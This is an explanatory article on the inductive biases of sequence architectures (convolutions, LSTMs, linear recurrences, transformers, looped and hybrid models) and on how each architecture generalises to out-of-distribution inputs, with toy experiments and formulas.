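# Inductive biases of sequence architectures and out-of-distribution generalisation

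## What is an inductive bias, and why does it matter on unfamiliar inputs?

A sequence model is a program that reads a list of symbols (tokens) and computes an output from them, often a prediction of the next token. The language models behind chat assistants are the best-known kind. Engineers build sequence models with one of a few designs, called architectures: convolutional networks, recurrent networks, state-space models and transformers. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the outputs match a large set of examples.

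An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one function over others that fit the training examples equally well. Tom Mitchell's classic 1980 definition, quoted by Gordon and Desjardins, is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples. A structural prior is an inductive bias that the architecture's design fixes before training. Inductive biases matter most on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data, because the training examples constrain the model least there.

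### How much the training data leave open

There are 2^10 = 1,024 binary strings of length 10, and 2^1,024 possible functions that label each string 0 or 1. Suppose a learner sees the correct labels for 512 strings and reproduces them all. Each of the other 512 strings could still have either label, so 2^512 functions (about 10^154) fit the training data perfectly. For any unseen string, exactly half of those functions output 0 and half output 1. Another labelled string halves the number of candidates but leaves the even split on every remaining string unchanged.

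A learner with no preference among the candidates should therefore do no better than a coin. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, ran a smaller version of this: 128 strings of seven bits, 64 of them with labels, and so 2^64 functions that fit. Their unbiased learner picked uniformly among the functions that fit, and it scored at chance on the other 64 strings. Neural networks did far better when the true rule was simple. To find out why, the researchers asked how often a network with random weights happens to compute each function *f*:

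$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[N(\theta) = f]\, P(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Here $N(\theta)$ is the function that the network computes with weights $\theta$, and the bracket is 1 when that function is *f* and 0 otherwise. Functions with short descriptions appeared far more often, with $P(f)$ falling roughly as $2^{-K(f)}$, where $K(f)$ estimates the length of the shortest description of *f*. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows at about $2^K$, so the two exponentials roughly cancel and complicated functions don't outweigh simple ones just by being more numerous.

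The researchers could also weaken this preference, by drawing the initial weights of one type of network from a wider distribution. The altered network still fitted all 64 training labels. It did significantly worse than the original on unseen strings when the target was simple, and on very complex targets both did badly. (Strictly, this is a change in initialisation and not in the network's wiring, a difference that matters below.)

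In the string example, enough data would eventually close the gap, since 1,024 labels leave nothing to guess. On OOD inputs, more data from the same source don't help at all. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, set out the argument for language models. Up to a constant, the loss that such a model minimises is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution *p* and the model's distribution *q*:

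$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

A sequence with $p(x) = 0$ adds nothing to the loss, so two models can complete a zero-probability prompt in opposite ways and still have the same loss, even with infinite training data.

Reizinger and colleagues tested this on a toy language in which every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" already breaks the ordering rule, so it has probability zero in training, but a model can still make the counts match by adding two b's. Averaged over 20 training runs, a transformer matched the counts on 43.7% of such prompts, compared with about zero before training. The researchers then trained two more models with an extra loss term, which rewarded good completions of these prompts in one model and bad completions in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but behaved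 very differently on the rule-breaking prompts.

In natural text, however, hardly any prompt has a probability of exactly zero. Reizinger and colleagues prove a related result for this case in a simplified setting. For a data distribution that supports in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt), there is another distribution, arbitrarily close to it, that does not. A model can therefore get a very good test score whether or not it can learn in context.

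### What "no free lunch" does and does not imply

The usual theoretical reference is David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, published in the 1990s. It shows that for any finite set of inputs, every algorithm has the same expected error on unseen inputs when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty or nasty. There are four ways to label those two. Any prediction gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in one, so the average error is one half. This holds even for a learner that bets against every pattern it has seen.

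The no-free-lunch argument depends almost entirely on the uniform average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that using this average amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the next bowl is still fifty-fifty however many one has tasted. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, uses the average to show that performance depends on how well an algorithm is aligned with the problems it meets, but he doesn't advocate it either. He argues that without some assumption about those problems, nobody can formally justify even cross-validation (choosing the method that did best on held-out data) over choosing the method that did worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever postulates the uniform distribution. Regardless of that dispute, the weaker lesson holds that every learner that works from data alone fails on some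 problem where another learner succeeds.

Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem doesn't imply that every task needs its own architecture. The theorem averages over all possible labellings of the data, and Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that almost all of these are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the full table of labels can reproduce them. Real datasets compress well, and neural networks seem to be biased towards such data across very different domains. Image networks generalised on tables of airline delays and advertising clicks after the researchers reshaped them into pictures, and language models with random weights already gave higher probability to simple number sequences.

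In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) see their results as a challenge to the idea that one architecture could be optimal for a vast range of tasks. They replaced the fixed non-linear functions inside a transformer with curves optimised for a single algorithmic task, such as addition. The altered transformers learned that task much faster or generalised better on it, but many did worse than a standard transformer on other tasks. The gains on ordinary text and code were small.

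These two positions conflict less than they appear to. A shared bias towards simplicity can explain why networks generalise at all without explaining which of several fairly simple rules a given network will learn. Mingard and colleagues also separate these questions and address only the first. Differences between architectures fall under the second.

The theorem concerns the existence of problems on which a learner does badly. Goldblum and colleagues note that this is separate from a model failing when its inputs shift after training, so the theorem also isn't evidence that models must fail on unfamiliar inputs.

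### Where the preference comes from

The architecture is only one source of inductive bias. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) also list the representation of the data, the error metric and the training algorithm, and argue that the initial weights are another source.

They trained networks of four architectures to learn simple concepts, such as "red and not square", from a handful of labelled objects. With random initial weights and ten labelled objects, accuracy after 200 training steps ranged from 78% to 86%, depending on the architecture and on whether the objects were presented as pictures or as bits. The researchers then used meta-learning, which searches for good initial weights by training on many related tasks, and the range narrowed to between 93.5% and 94.7%. A gap between architectures that start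 from random weights may therefore be a poor guide to how the same architectures compare with other initial weights. However, every architecture did poorly on tasks far from those used in meta-learning.

The optimiser also contributes an inductive bias. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one after another. Starting from identical weights, networks trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how weights interact, forgot less of the earlier versions than networks trained with two more common optimisers, and represented the digits in fewer dimensions. The objective can also change OOD behaviour without changing the test loss, as the extra loss terms in the toy-language experiment above show.

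Data order is another source of inductive bias, because a network trained on the same examples in a different order follows a different path through the space of weights. A seed is the random number that determines the initial weights and the data order in a training run, so repeating a run with several seeds varies both.

Tokenisation, the step that cuts text into tokens, also has an effect. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) measures how much the probability of a string of characters changes when the string has its own token. It reports that this effect did not fade over training, even in the largest models it covers, which have 850 million parameters. How tokenisation interacts with architecture is less clear. In Teney and colleagues' work on single-task transformers, improvements carried over between text cut into characters and text cut into larger pieces. Teney, Jiang and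 colleagues found no such transfer with a later version of the method in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026).

From here on, the subject is architecture, which an outsider can learn before training starts and which stays the same across seeds and datasets. Architecture also includes details that family names such as "transformer" leave out. In that later study, which covers over 6,000 small models, Teney and colleagues changed only a transformer's non-linear functions, using 128 numbers in all. This improved training efficiency or final performance on all seven datasets they tried. Whether this holds beyond 120 million parameters is an open question.

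### What counts as unfamiliar

Inputs can depart from the training distribution in quite different ways, and a model that copes with one may fail on another.

Unfamiliar inputs can be longer than any sequence in training. Handling such inputs correctly is called length generalisation. Teney and colleagues trained transformers to copy lists of 2 to 10 tokens and then tested them on longer lists, where the standard design failed completely.

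Unfamiliar inputs can also combine known parts in a new way. A model's training data may include "walk twice", "walk left" and "jump twice" but not "jump left", even though both words appear in the other phrases.

Unfamiliar inputs can also separate two rules that always agreed in training. Suppose every training string consists of a's followed by an equal number of b's. Each string then follows both a counting rule and an ordering rule, so the data can't show which one a model relies on. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) test this in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* with the prompt "bbaab". No completion can fix the order, but adding one more a makes the counts match, so the completion shows whether the model still follows the counting rule.

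The case of most practical interest is a new situation for a deployed assistant. Suppose that in training all instructions came from the user, and the assistant now reads a web page that contains an instruction. "Follow instructions" and "do what the user wants" led to the same behaviour on every training example, but now lead to different behaviour. This resembles the toy language, except that there anyone can check that a prompt has probability zero. In complex real-world data, as Mészáros and colleagues observe, even defining what is out-of-distribution isn't obvious. For this reason, most of the clean evidence about architectures comes from toy tasks, and applying it to assistants requires a further argument.

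### Representing a rule, learning it, and predicting that it will be learned

People often confuse three questions about architectures and generalisation: whether a model can represent a rule, whether training finds it, and whether an observer could have predicted the outcome of training.

Expressivity is about what some setting of the weights could compute. Training can't find a rule that no setting of the weights implements, and it may still fail to find one that some setting does. The network of Mingard and colleagues was large enough to express every labelling of the 128 strings, including the correct one, but over 1,000 random starts it settled on many different functions. Pascanu and colleagues conclude that expressivity arguments from the architecture alone can mislead people choosing between models, since the optimiser helps determine which functions are reachable. Expressivity also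 depends on whether the model uses chain of thought, intermediate text that it writes and can reread before answering, because the same weights can compute more when they run repeatedly over their own output.

Learnability is about what training finds, which often has to be stated as a frequency across seeds. Mészáros and colleagues trained transformers on strings that start with b and contain an even number of a's, then gave them prompts that start with a. The models kept the number of a's even 44.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points over five seeds. With a spread that wide, some runs must have scored high and others close to zero, so it would be a poor summary to say simply that transformers do or don't learn the rule.

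Predicting how an architecture will generalise is harder than explaining a result afterwards, when it's usually possible to find some feature of the architecture that seems to account for it. Mingard and colleagues show that limited forecasts are possible. They estimated the network's bias towards some functions over others from 100 million random settings of the weights, without any training, and combined this with how well functions of each complexity tend to fit the data. This predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned. But the forecast concerns a distribution over many runs, in a system with only 128 possible inputs. Nobody can tabulate the functions of a language model like this, so a forecast about one has to rest on less detailed knowledge.

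## What does each sequence architecture build in?

Every architecture covered here represents a text as a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one per token, and passes them through a stack of layers. A typical layer has a mixing step, which brings information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each vector separately. The architectures differ mainly in the mixing step. Below, $x_t$ is the vector that enters a layer at position *t*. Unless otherwise noted, position *t* receives information only from itself and earlier positions, as in a language model that predicts the next token.

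### Convolution

A one-dimensional convolution computes each output from a few neighbouring inputs:

$$y_t = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} W_j\, x_{t-j}$$

Here $y_t$ is the output at position *t*, *k* is the filter width, and $W_j$ is the weight matrix for the token *j* places back. The matrices depend on the distance *j* but not on the position *t*, so the layer applies the same filter everywhere. Moving a phrase five places to the right moves its outputs by the same amount, apart from effects at the edges. A local pattern learned near the start of a text therefore works just as well 10,000 tokens later.

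Locality in a convolutional network is a hard limit. One layer of width 3 combines the current token and the two before it. Each further layer extends the reach by another *k* − 1 tokens, so *L* plain layers reach

$$R = 1 + L(k-1)$$

tokens, which is 21 for ten layers of width 3. If the correct output depends on a word 30 places back, no setting of the weights can produce it reliably.

Dilation extends the reach without adding weights, by leaving gaps between the tokens that a filter combines. With a gap of *g*, a filter of width 3 combines the tokens at *t*, *t* − *g* and *t* − 2*g*, which adds 2*g* tokens to the reach. If *g* doubles from layer to layer (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512), ten layers reach

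$$1 + 2(1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 512) = 1 + 2 \times 1{,}023 = 2{,}047$$

tokens. To generate the next token, a convolutional network has to store only the recent inputs that its filters still need, so its memory doesn't grow with the length of the text.

### Recurrent networks and the LSTM's gates

A recurrent network replaces the fixed window with a running summary. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, give the most basic update as

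$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + x_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state after token *t*, *W* is a square matrix of weights, and tanh squashes every entry to between −1 and 1. The same *W* applies at every step, and the output of one step is an input to the next. After 1,000 tokens the state has gone through 1,000 non-linear updates in a row, even in a network with one layer. The state stays the same size throughout, so everything the network keeps from the text has to fit into it.

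In principle the reach is unlimited. In practice, training adjusts the weights by tracing how a small change in an early state would alter a later output, and that effect passes through every step in between. If each step shrinks it to 90% of its size, about 0.003% remains after 100 steps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, reduces this problem with a second state, the cell $c_t$, and with gates that control what enters and leaves it. The standard modern form is

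$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices *W* and *U* and the vectors *b* are learned weights, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde c_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell the rest of the network receives. With a forget gate of 0.99, about 37% of a stored value remains after 100 steps. When the forget gate, input gate and candidate are all near 1, the cell increases by about one per token, so it acts as a counter.

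The serial chain of updates is also why these networks fell out of favour for large models. Each update has to wait for the previous one, so training can't process the positions of a text in parallel. Mishra and colleagues argue that small states are a further handicap and explain most of the gap in language modelling between older recurrent networks and newer linear ones.

### Linear recurrence

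Linear recurrent networks, including state-space models such as Mamba, drop the non-linear function between one state and the next:

$$h_t = A(x_t)\, h_{t-1} + B(x_t)$$

The matrix $A(x_t)$ determines what happens to the old state, and $B(x_t)$ is what the current token adds. Both can depend on the token in complicated ways, as long as the update is linear in $h_{t-1}$. Two consecutive updates then combine into one update of the same form:

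$$h_2 = A_2(A_1 h_0 + B_1) + B_2 = (A_2 A_1)\, h_0 + (A_2 B_1 + B_2)$$

A computer can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, covering 1,024 steps in about ten rounds. A tanh between the steps would prevent this, because two non-linear updates don't in general simplify into one. Without the tanh, however, even a long text doesn't put the state through a long chain of non-linear processing, because any number of updates within a layer amounts to a single linear map of the initial state plus a constant, with coefficients that depend on the tokens. What such a layer can track depends on the eigenvalues of *A*, the factors by which *A* stretches, shrinks or flips parts of the state.

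In current models the state is usually a matrix that works like a lookup table. One widely used design is Gated DeltaNet, whose update *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) writes as

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the state and *I* is the identity matrix. The layer computes three vectors from each token: a key $k_t$, under which it stores something, a value $v_t$, which is what it stores, and a query $q_t$, with which it looks something up to get the output $o_t$. The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much old content survives and how strongly the layer writes. To see what the formula does, look up the key that the layer has just written, assuming that it has length 1:

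$$S_t k_t = \alpha_t(1-\beta_t)\, S_{t-1}k_t + \beta_t v_t$$

When $\beta_t$ is close to 1, the new value replaces the old one under the key $k_t$. Content under keys at right angles to $k_t$ only fades by the factor $\alpha_t$. A table with 128-dimensional keys can hold at most 128 keys at right angles to one another, so entries must eventually interfere as more are added. Mishra and colleagues report that these models do worse than transformers at retrieving details from their context.

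### Softmax attention

A transformer stores the whole history instead of a summary. Each attention layer computes a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$, a key $k_t = W_K x_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V x_t$ for every token, and then a weighted average of values:

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s, \qquad a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_r / \sqrt{d})}$$

The weight $a_{t,s}$ is the share of attention that token *t* gives to token *s*, and *d* is the dimension of the key vectors. The layer uses the same three matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ for every token. Information from any earlier token can reach the current one in a single step, whether that token is 2 or 20,000 places back. To allow this, the model has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a store called the KV cache, which grows in proportion to the length of the text.

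A simple linear recurrence computes a similar sum. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) writes one such update as $S_t = \gamma S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$, with a fixed decay γ between 0 and 1. Unrolling it and looking up $q_t$ gives

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} \gamma^{\,t-s}\,(k_s^\top q_t)\, v_s$$

so this layer also weights values by how well keys match the query, but it has a built-in preference for recent tokens. Plain softmax attention has none.

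Attention can also be local, as in sliding-window attention, where each token attends only to the last *W* tokens. A stack of such layers therefore has the same limit on reach as a stack of convolutions. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) points out that the remaining difference is in the weights, which are fixed in a convolution but depend on the tokens' content in windowed attention.

Without a causal mask (the rule that a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens) and without any signal for position, attention takes no account of word order at all. Stack the token vectors as the rows of a matrix *X*, and write *Q*, *K* and *V* for the matrices of queries, keys and values. Let *P* be a matrix that shuffles the rows. Shuffling the input turns *Q* into *PQ*, and likewise for *K* and *V*, so the layer computes

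$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{PQK^\top P^\top}{\sqrt d}\right) PV \;=\; P\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right) P^\top P\, V \;=\; P\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right) V$$

The first equality holds because softmax normalises each row separately, so shuffling the scores before or after it makes no difference. The second holds because $P^\top P$ is the identity. Permuting the inputs therefore only permutes the outputs. Feed-forward networks preserve this symmetry because they process each token separately, so it holds for a stack of any depth. In "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", the word "dog" would get the same vector.

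Position encodings break this symmetry, and so does a causal mask, though less directly. In one masked layer, the output at the last token still doesn't depend on the order of the tokens before it. But each of those earlier tokens has averaged over a different set of predecessors, so their vectors now contain information about the order, which a second layer can use. Convolutions and recurrent networks need neither encodings nor a mask to represent order, because their update rules already depend on it.

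### Hybrids and the comparison

A hybrid stacks both kinds of layer:

$$z^{(\ell+1)} = z^{(\ell)} + M_\ell\big(z^{(\ell)}\big)$$

where $z^{(\ell)}$ holds the vectors of all tokens at layer ℓ, and the mixing step $M_\ell$ is a recurrence in some layers and attention in others (the formula leaves out the feed-forward networks). The main motive is that attention makes up for the weak retrieval of a fixed-size state, while the recurrent layers keep the cost of long texts down.

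According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), developers combine linear recurrent layers with either a few layers of full attention or sliding-window attention. Full-attention layers need more memory as the text gets longer, while the memory needed for recurrent layers and sliding-window attention stays constant. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes the sliding-window version as using the recurrent state to compress the long history and the window to perform exact local operations, such as comparing nearby tokens. This version can therefore reproduce a word-for-word detail from far back in the text only if the recurrent state has preserved it.

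The table compares the families for one pass over a text of *n* tokens through *L* layers, without chain of thought.

| Family | What the model reuses | Steps between tokens *d* apart | Memory after *n* tokens | Serial computation behind the last output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution of width *k* | One filter per layer, at every position | About *d*/(*k* − 1) layers, or about log₂ *d* with doubling dilation | Constant | *L* layers |
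| Non-linear recurrent network | One transition per layer, at every step | *d* updates | Constant | Grows in proportion to *n* |
| Linear recurrent network | One rule per layer for computing *A* and *B*, at every step | *d* updates, which merge into one linear map | Constant | *L* non-linear layers, each with about log₂ *n* rounds of merging |
| Transformer | One set of query, key and value maps per layer, at every token | One attention step | Grows in proportion to *n* | *L* layers |
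| Hybrid of linear recurrence and full attention | Both of the above, in different layers | One attention step | Grows with *n*, in the attention layers only | As for the linear recurrent network |

### Why sharing weights across positions isn't the same as reusing a step

Transformers and recurrent networks both apply the same weights at every position. A recurrent network also feeds its output at each position back into those weights at the next position. A transformer layer instead processes all tokens in parallel and passes its results only to the next layer.

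In a shell-game task with three cups and a ball, each token names two cups to swap, and the model has to report where the ball ends up. The natural rule is $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $s_t$ is the ball's position after swap $t$ and $x_t$ is the token for that swap. A recurrent network can learn $f$ once and apply it to every swap, however long the game. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) argues that a transformer that works swap by swap has to represent each new position in a higher layer than the one before. A 40-layer model of this kind runs out of layers after about 40 swaps. Because each layer has its own weights, training also has to produce the same rule up to 40 times.

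A transformer can also combine swaps instead of following them one at a time. Two successive swaps are equivalent to one rearrangement of the cups, so one layer can combine neighbouring swaps, the next can combine those pairs, and so on, with ten layers being enough for 1,024 swaps. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that, for a broad class of such problems, a number of layers proportional to log *n* is necessary and sufficient for a sequence of length *n*, but they note that the proof concerns what transformers can represent, not what they can learn. Some rules also allow a faster method. With only two cups, the ball's final position depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, so a model could count the swaps instead of following the ball.

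Several different computations can therefore produce the right answer on every training game of up to 20 swaps. A recurrent network's design favours the one that repeats a single step, while a transformer's design doesn't single it out. This difference may affect what each model does on swap 21.

Mozer and colleagues think the upward movement of information through the layers also causes errors in ordinary language. In their example, Fred takes the day off, pulls out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. They cite work on Gemma2-9B, a small language model from Google, in which the deeper layers interpreted "bank" as a river bank, but the shallow layers could not use that interpretation at later tokens. A model may then answer that Fred will probably find a cash machine there. They add that newer and more powerful models make this error much less often. Chain of thought is one remedy, because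 a conclusion that the model writes down re-enters at the bottom layer. Mozer and colleagues see this as an inefficient workaround for inferences that people make automatically.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer, also called a weight-tied or depth-recurrent transformer, applies the same block of layers several times. The idea goes back to Universal Transformers and ALBERT, two designs from 2019 and 2020. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, use the update

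$$H^{(t)} = \mathrm{Block}_\theta\big(H^{(t-1)} + H^{(0)}\big), \qquad t = 1, \dots, K$$

Here *t* counts loops, not tokens, $H^{(t)}$ holds the vectors of all tokens after loop *t*, $H^{(0)}$ is the original input, θ is the shared weights, and *K* is the number of loops. A block of three layers that runs 20 times gives each token 60 layers of computation using the weights of only three. In the shell game, the block could learn once how to combine swaps and apply the same operation at every level.

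Looping repeats the same step across depth rather than time. Mozer and colleagues point out that the tracked state still has to move to a greater depth with each update, so a fixed number of loops limits the model just as a fixed number of layers does. A looped model can handle longer inputs only if it runs for more loops or uses them efficiently.

Kuo and colleagues tested how this prior affects OOD behaviour by training models to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, then testing them on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. They used 32 seeds per method and no position encodings. Ordinary transformers with 3 and 60 layers learned the training lengths but failed on slightly longer numbers. Looped models averaged 34.2% accuracy on the longer numbers after training with 20 loops, and 22.1% after training with as many loops as digits. These scores are generous because a problem counts as solved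 if any loop count gives the right answer.

Results for the looped models also varied widely between runs. Some stayed accurate far beyond the training lengths, while others with the same design and similar training accuracy collapsed almost immediately. The standard deviation across runs was roughly 7 to 12 percentage points, compared with less than one point for the ordinary transformers, which consistently failed. Sampling the loop count from a learned probability distribution during training raised the average to 45.0% and cut the spread to 2.7 points. On a copying task, the same method also cut the spread but did worse than matching the number of loops to the input length (43.2% against 68.7%).

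Looped models that extrapolate sometimes reuse a step much as their design suggests. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small looped models to start from one entity and follow a chain of relations, using inputs of at most 12 tokens. In one design, the model held the current entity at a fixed position and followed one relation per loop. An internal marker distinguished unused relations from used ones. Liang et al. estimated this marker from early positions, then intervened on the 14th step of longer chains. When they replaced a relation's state with its "already used" version, accuracy at that step fell to 9.4%. Adding the marker back restored accuracy to 93.8%, the same as without intervention.

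This is good evidence that the model runs the same computation beyond its training lengths. But Liang and colleagues also found that the stored states deteriorate on very long chains, and that the models rarely correct small errors, which accumulate. The models sometimes reached correct answers on long inputs through shortcuts, without representing every intermediate step, so such answers are weak evidence that a model has learned the intended procedure.

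Looping alone may not be enough on harder tasks. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on networks of up to 32 variables, each either a given number or the result of arithmetic on other variables, and tested them on networks of up to 128. Looped models that learned only from final answers did slightly better than ordinary transformers, but both failed on all but small networks, even within the training range. A looped model got near-perfect results at every size when the researchers added three things: training targets for each loop, a step that converted the internal state to discrete symbols between loops, and practice at correcting deliberately introduced errors. The looped design probably helped here because the training targets specified which step to repeat.

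Extra loops can also make performance worse. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) examines eight released models from four families. "Carry-loop" models predicted text best within the number of loops used in training, and their reasoning-tuned versions got worse with each additional loop. "Re-read-loop" models improved or levelled off. The names suggest that the second kind receives the input again at every loop, as in the formula above. If so, the result fits earlier work reviewed in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026), in which feeding the input back in appears necessary but not sufficient for extrapolation. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) presents what it describes as probably the first theoretical guarantees on how far a trained block can extrapolate and when additional loops become harmful, for the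 task of finding which points in a graph are connected.

### What current open-weight models use

Developers' documents from 2026 describe two main approaches among large open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Some developers build hybrids of attention and linear recurrence, and others keep attention in every layer but reduce the computing resources that most of it needs.

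Kimi K3, a hybrid model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 layers of a form of attention called Gated MLA, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. Kimi Delta Attention is a linear recurrence, despite its name. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes it as a finer-grained Gated DeltaNet, in which each dimension of the key has its own rate of forgetting. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters that combines Mamba layers with attention. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models repeat a block of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one layer of full attention, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), an outside analysis of the released weights.

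*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the developers' paper on a later model with the same ratio, reports that the hybrid beat a transformer with full attention on eight of nine selected benchmarks, and a hybrid with sliding windows on seven of nine. The paper cautions that these comparisons don't show which component caused each improvement. They also measure overall performance, so they are little help in predicting how such a model generalises to unfamiliar inputs.

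DeepSeek and Xiaomi have stayed with attention. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compresses the keys and values of several tokens into one entry, and in some layers each token attends only to a selection of these entries. A small sliding window of uncompressed tokens preserves local detail. The smaller *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has 40 layers. The first two use sliding windows and the rest use compressed, sparse attention. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) alternates runs of layers that attend only to the last 128 tokens with single layers that attend to the whole text. Its developers also call this a hybrid, but in the terms used here it is a transformer because it has no recurrent layers.

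Some recurrent models still use convolutions as components. Gated DeltaNet passes its queries, keys and values through short convolutions before updating the state. The architecture diagram in Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), also shows convolutions inside that model's recurrent layers. A single recurrent layer in these models therefore has both a fixed-size memory of everything earlier and a built-in bias towards combining immediate neighbours.

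None of these models uses an LSTM or another non-linear recurrence to mix tokens. Much of the clean evidence on inductive bias comes from comparing LSTMs with plain transformers, and it doesn't carry over directly to a model like Kimi K3. Its recurrent layers lack the LSTM's chain of non-linear updates, and its 24 attention layers allow it to fit the same data in other ways.

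## When training data fit two rules, which rule does each architecture learn?

An architecture makes some rules easier to compute than others, but that doesn't determine which rule a model will learn. Researchers study this choice by training models on data that fit two or more rules equally well, then testing them on inputs for which the rules produce different outputs. A consistent choice between the rules must then come from the learner, not the data. Linguists used the same reasoning decades earlier to debate how children learn grammatical rules that the sentences they hear don't fully determine.

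The optimiser and initial weights can also affect which rule a model learns, so a comparison of architectures isolates the architecture's effect only if these are the same for every model, or if the result holds when they change.

### Learning from a single example

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, applied the method with as little as one training example. They compare this to the quiz question "If *f*(3) is 6, what is *f*(4)?" The answer is 6 if *f* is constant, 7 if *f* adds 3 and 8 if *f* doubles its input.

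The models were small LSTMs, convolutional networks and transformers, usually trained with 100 seeds per setting. Each had an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Some LSTMs had attention, which lets the decoder read all the encoder's states instead of only the last one.

One way to measure a model's preference is to count the runs that agree with a rule on every test input. This is easy to interpret, but a run that makes a single mistake counts for nothing. The researchers therefore also used description length, which is the amount of information needed to send the test answers to someone who has the same model. Sender and receiver start with identical models trained on the training examples. The sender transmits one block of answers, both retrain with that block included, and so on. The total cost is

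$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p_{t-1}(y_t \mid x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is a test input, $y_t$ is the answer that a candidate rule gives for it, and $p_{t-1}$ is the model's distribution after training on everything sent so far. An answer that the model already expects with certainty costs nothing, while one to which it gives a probability of one half costs about 0.69 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). The researchers computed *L* once with the answers of one rule and once with the answers of the other. The rule with the smaller total is the one the model prefers, either because the model follows it already or because it picks the rule up quickly.

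The table gives the main results. Each percentage is the share of runs that followed the rule perfectly, and each range covers LSTMs without and with attention.

| Choice of rules | Training data | LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count or memorise | 40 a's → 40 b's | Count (99–100%) | Memorise (98%) | Memorise (97%) |
| Add, multiply or memorise | 20 a's → 40 b's | Multiply (94–98%) | Memorise (100%) | Memorise (100%) |
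| Hierarchical or linear | Four strings of nine symbols | Hierarchical, weakly (5–30%) | Linear (100%) | Hierarchical (69%) |
| Compose or memorise | 40 words alone, 36 of them also after "thrice" | No run followed either rule perfectly | Compose (75%) | Memorise (by description length) |

In the counting task, a model that memorises writes 40 b's whatever the input, and a model that counts writes as many b's as there were a's. Nearly every LSTM counted after training on one pair of strings. This fits the LSTM's design, since the value in its cell can increase by one with each token.

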